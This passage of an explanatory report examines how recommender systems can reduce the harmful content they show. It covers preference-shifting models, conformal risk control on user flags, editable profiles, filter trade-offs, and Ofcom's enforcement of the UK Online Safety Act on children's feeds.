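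If the vectors are short enough, each recommendation policy leads to exactly one settled taste (Theorem 2), which a simple repeated calculation finds quickly. Researchers can then compare policies by the taste each one leads to in the long run.

The condition is very strict. With the settings of the film experiment described below, no film's inner product with a user's inherent taste could exceed about 0.0004, so users would hardly prefer one film to another. The condition requires the product of the vectors' lengths to be small. Chee and colleagues argue that rescaling can always satisfy the condition, but their rescaling shortens the item vectors and lengthens u₀ by the same factor, which leaves that product unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment, although tastes settled in every simulation the researchers ran.

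Alternating optimisation is a natural shortcut that finds the best recommendations for the user's current taste, calculates where that taste would settle, and repeats until nothing changes. By Theorem 1, each round picks the most clickable items, so the penalty for harm has no effect. The result can fall short of the best policy by any amount (Theorem 3).

An invented example, simplified from the proof, shows how. The first number in each vector is high for exercise. The second is positive for content about getting thin and negative for content about getting strong. The user's inherent taste is (2, 0). The platform can recommend a weight-loss workout at (1, 1) or a strength workout at (0.99, −1), both harmless. A crash-diet clip at (0, 1) exists elsewhere. With α = 0.5, β = 0.15 and c = 2, the long-run results are:

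| Recommended video | Match with u₀ | Settled taste | P(click) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-loss workout | 2.00 | (1.20, 0.72) | 77% | 4.5% |
| Strength workout | 1.98 | (1.21, −0.68) | 77% | 1.4% |

The shortcut recommends the weight-loss workout because it matches the user's initial taste slightly better. The user's taste then moves towards thinness, which makes that workout look even better, and the shortcut stops there. The strength workout would have earned almost exactly as many clicks with less than a third of the harm.

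"By any amount" is less alarming than it sounds. The gap between two policies can grow without limit only because w can, since their chances of harm can differ by at most 100 percentage points.

### The film experiment

Chee and colleagues also developed a method that adjusts the recommendations a little at a time, calculating how each adjustment would change the user's settled taste. They tested it on film ratings from MovieLens, using the 100 most-rated films and 100 users in each of five genres. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. The recommender showed one film at a time, and w was 100.

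| Genre | P(harm), new method | P(harm), alternating | P(click), new method | P(click), alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.810 | 0.774 |
| Adventure | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.676 | 0.666 |
| Comedy | 0.045 | 0.054 | 0.717 | 0.684 |
| Fantasy | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.649 | 0.662 |
| Science fiction | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.812 | 0.742 |

In science fiction, the new method cut the chance of harm by a third and raised clicks. In fantasy, the chance of harm was the same and alternating optimisation got slightly more clicks, although the paper describes the new method as better on both measures in every genre. Random recommendations did much worse than either method. In science fiction, they had a 0.129 chance of harm because users ignored them more often and looked elsewhere.

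The films and starting tastes came from real data, but the users' behaviour was simulated. Their tastes changed according to the same equation that the new method was built to exploit, and real people might not respond this way. The recommender also knew exactly which films were harmful. Films with severe profanity are a poor stand-in for videos that promote self-harm. The new method's advantage shrank when the researchers made users more attached to their inherent tastes, or made harmful films more influential relative to harmless ones.

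The extra clicks also raise an ethical problem, because the method gets them partly by moving people towards films they will become more likely to click. A platform could use the same technique to increase clicks without any concern for harm, and some research the paper cites treats deliberately changing people's preferences as manipulation. In the example above, the strength workout looks like the better recommendation, but the platform would be choosing for the user what they come to like.

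### A guarantee based on what users flag

Another approach is to limit the average share of recommended videos that users would flag, for example by pressing "Do not recommend". *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (De Toni, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) does this with a statistical method called conformal risk control, which works with any existing recommender and requires no retraining.

A model scores each candidate video, and the system drops every video that scores below a threshold t. To choose t, engineers take n users whose flags they already have and calculate R(t), the average share of these users' recommendations that they flagged. If L is the highest acceptable share, they choose the lowest t for which

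n/(n + 1) × R(t) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ L

The second term allows for the next user being the worst possible case, someone who would flag everything. With 999 users and a limit of 1%, the calculation might look like this:

| Threshold t | Share flagged, R(t) | Left side of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.50% | 1.60% |
| 0.3 | 0.95% | 1.05% |
| 0.4 | 0.85% | 0.95% |

Of these thresholds, the engineers would choose 0.4. The flagged share is below 1% at 0.3, but not by enough to cover the worst case. With only 99 users, the second term would use up the entire 1%, so R(t) would have to be zero.

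The method guarantees that the expected flagged share for a new user is at most L, however inaccurate the scoring model is, provided that the new user statistically resembles the earlier ones and that raising the threshold never raises the flagged share. But the limit applies to the average across users, so a platform would meet a 1% limit if nine users in ten saw nothing unwanted and the tenth found 10% of their feed unwanted.

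De Toni and colleagues tested the method on data from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and it met its targets. But with a bad scoring model, the method can remove too much. If an unwanted video has the highest score, any threshold that removes it also removes every other video. The researchers filled the gaps with videos the user had already watched without flagging. A few people flagged a video only on the second viewing, which broke the guarantee until the researchers excluded videos the user had skipped immediately the first time.

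Removing videos without replacing them sharply reduced ranking quality. Replacing them reduced it less, but both approaches left out new videos that people might have enjoyed. To eliminate unwanted content completely, the system had to remove or replace every recommendation.

The guarantee can fail when people's tastes change, because the method assumes that their views of what is unwanted stay the same. Someone who starts recovering from an eating disorder may be distressed by diet videos they accepted last month, including old ones the system treats as safe replacements. Recalculating the threshold often would help.

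A target for reducing the share of unwanted content wouldn't help someone who objects less and less to harmful content. A person who becomes absorbed in extreme dieting may stop flagging videos about it, so the measured share of unwanted content falls while the harm increases. The system would meet its target because the target measures what people object to, which may be very different from what harms them.

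Flags are also scarce. Only about 29% of the Kuaishou users gave any negative feedback in a month, and 60% of those flagged fewer than one video in 1,000. The people who flag most disproportionately influence the threshold, so others may lose more videos than necessary.

### Correcting or resetting a profile

User controls let people correct the recommender's estimate of their interests before the feedback loop strengthens it. TikTok's "Not interested" button had some effect in tests by Kaplan and colleagues. De Toni and colleagues cite research in which many people didn't know about YouTube's version, found it hard to use or saw little effect. They also found that about 8% of the Kuaishou users they studied were shown a video again after reporting it.

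Reporting a video to moderators does not reliably get it removed. According to Lisbon Council's *Outcomes of Reporting Harmful Content Among 11-17-Year-Olds*, British children who reported harmful content in late 2025 were more than twice as likely as those who reported it earlier in the year to be told that the platform would look into it, but platforms removed the content less often.

A more direct control would let people read and edit their profiles. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (Öncel, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a language model describes a user's taste in ordinary words and the recommender works from that description. Deleting a film genre from the description made the system recommend fewer films of that genre.

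Replacing "enjoys horror" with "dislikes horror" consistently reduced horror recommendations only if the researchers had trained the system on descriptions that included dislikes. A system that has learned only from likes may not treat "no dieting videos" in a user's profile as a request to avoid them.

Readable profiles made recommendations less accurate. With one common recommender, the ranking score fell by about 6% for films, 16% for clothes and 28% for songs. Overlapping interests were also harder to edit. Drama, for example, was difficult to remove, partly because so many films combine it with other genres. Similarly, someone who deletes "dieting" but keeps "gym routines" and "low-calorie cooking" might still see dieting content. A language model made all the edits, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would use such a control well.

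Instagram lets users adjust or reset the interests that determine their Reels recommendations, as Öncel and colleagues note. A reset breaks the feedback loop by discarding the user's accumulated history, but the model keeps what it has learned from other users, including the link between fitness and extreme dieting. The reset may even make the user more exposed to that link for a while, because a single like can strongly affect recommendations when the user has little history.

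All these controls depend on the user wanting less of the content. Someone with an eating disorder may want more.

### Support material, engagement and privacy

Filters can remove the material that helps people. Vanessa Longley, the chief executive of the eating disorder charity Beat, said that supportive online communities can benefit people in recovery, Eastern Eye reported. Videos about recovery share words and images with videos that promote eating disorders, so a filter that catches more of one will usually catch more of the other. Suppose a platform has 100 harmful videos and 400 about recovery:

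| Filter | Harmful videos removed | Recovery videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 90 | 80 |
| Strict | 98 | 180 |

Switching to the strict filter removes eight more harmful videos and 100 more recovery videos. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how much harm those eight would do and whether people who lose the recovery videos can find help elsewhere. A platform could use the strict filter only for recommendations, so that people could still find recovery videos by searching.

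Limiting the transfer may reduce engagement less than platforms fear. In the earlier example of ranking by watch time, the harmful clip had an expected watch time of 4.8 seconds, and the next-best clip had 3.6. If one recommendation in 50 were a clip like the harmful one and the rest averaged 3.6 seconds, replacing it with the next-best clip would reduce total watch time by about 0.7%. The loss would be larger for the few people who watch such clips to the end, and a company that refuses any measurable fall in use would still reject the change.

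To target protections at vulnerable people, a platform has to identify them. Platforms already estimate users' ages from information such as their names, voices, faces and viewing behaviour, according to Eastern Eye's *TikTok under UK investigation over child safety and age check concerns*. Inferring an illness is more intrusive and probably less accurate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 users have an eating disorder. A model that identifies 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 80 people who have the disorder and 495 who don't.

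Wrongly flagging someone does little harm if they only see fewer diet videos. But the platform would hold a list of people it suspects of being ill, which could leak or end up in its advertising profiles. Rules that apply to everyone avoid this but restrict many people who don't need protection. Rules for all under-18s are a compromise, though the platform still has to find out who is under 18.

### Children's feeds under the UK's Online Safety Act

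Since 25 July 2025, the Online Safety Act has required platforms to protect children from harmful content if children are likely to use the platform. Ofcom's *Investigation into TikTok's compliance with duties to protect children* (2026) sets out the main duties. Platforms must use "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent children of any age from encountering the most harmful content, including content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must also protect age groups at risk of harm from other content, such as bullying. Platforms can follow Ofcom's codes of practice or use other measures that are equally effective.

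The Act therefore regulates platforms' systems and doesn't guarantee that no child will see a harmful video. Ofcom said in its *Online safety industry bulletin September 2025* (2025) that it would examine how effectively platforms had set up their algorithms to block the most harmful material in children's feeds.

In March 2026 Ofcom asked the largest platforms to make children's feeds safer, among other demands. Meta agreed to extend Instagram's content settings for teenagers to Facebook. YouTube and TikTok made no significant new commitments and maintained that their feeds were already safe for children. On 21 May, Ofcom (2026) replied that its evidence suggested the feeds were "still not safe enough". Ofcom did not find that either company had broken the law, and it said in the accompanying report that it was not assessing compliance.

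Much of Ofcom's evidence came from surveys of children before and after the duties began. In November and December 2025, 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds recalled seeing or hearing harmful content in the previous four weeks, about the same as in the spring. When asked about one such occasion, 35% said they had been scrolling through their feed, compared with 37% before the duties, according to Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*. Of the secondary-school children who had seen harmful content, 53% recalled seeing it on TikTok and 36% on YouTube. TikTok's figure had risen by 9 percentage points, according to Lisbon Council's *Service Associated with Recalled Exposure to Harmful Content (11-17y)*.

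These results are disappointing, but they are a weak test of whether the law has made feeds safer. A child who saw 100 harmful videos in four weeks before the law and five videos in four weeks afterwards would count as exposed both times. The most common kinds of harmful content were bullying and hateful content, which children can encounter without a recommender. The second survey took place only four or five months after the duties began, and there was no comparison group of children in a country without such a law.

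The share of harmful recommendations fell in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's British tests of YouTube. This is compatible with Ofcom's surveys, because just as many children can still see harmful content even if each child sees less of it. But the results were similar in the United States, where the Act doesn't apply.

Protections for children also miss any child whom a platform treats as an adult. On 16 July 2026 Ofcom opened an investigation into TikTok, partly because age estimates of the kind TikTok uses may have failed to identify a significant proportion of children. Opening an investigation doesn't mean Ofcom has found a breach, and TikTok said it was confident that it complied with the Act. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

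Ofcom's record so far suggests that fines can be as hard to collect as to impose. By October 2026 it had opened 40 investigations in 18 months and imposed £7 million in penalties, most of which companies had not paid, according to Mondaq's *Challenging Ofcom Under The Online Safety Act*. Ofcom is also considering requiring independent audits of platforms' algorithms, or observing the algorithms remotely as they run. Either could provide the direct evidence about recommendations that its surveys lack.

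The British government plans to go further and bar under-16s from the major platforms, probably from spring 2027. A ban would keep younger teenagers away from these feeds if the age checks worked, but it wouldn't change what the feeds recommend to 16- and 17-year-olds.
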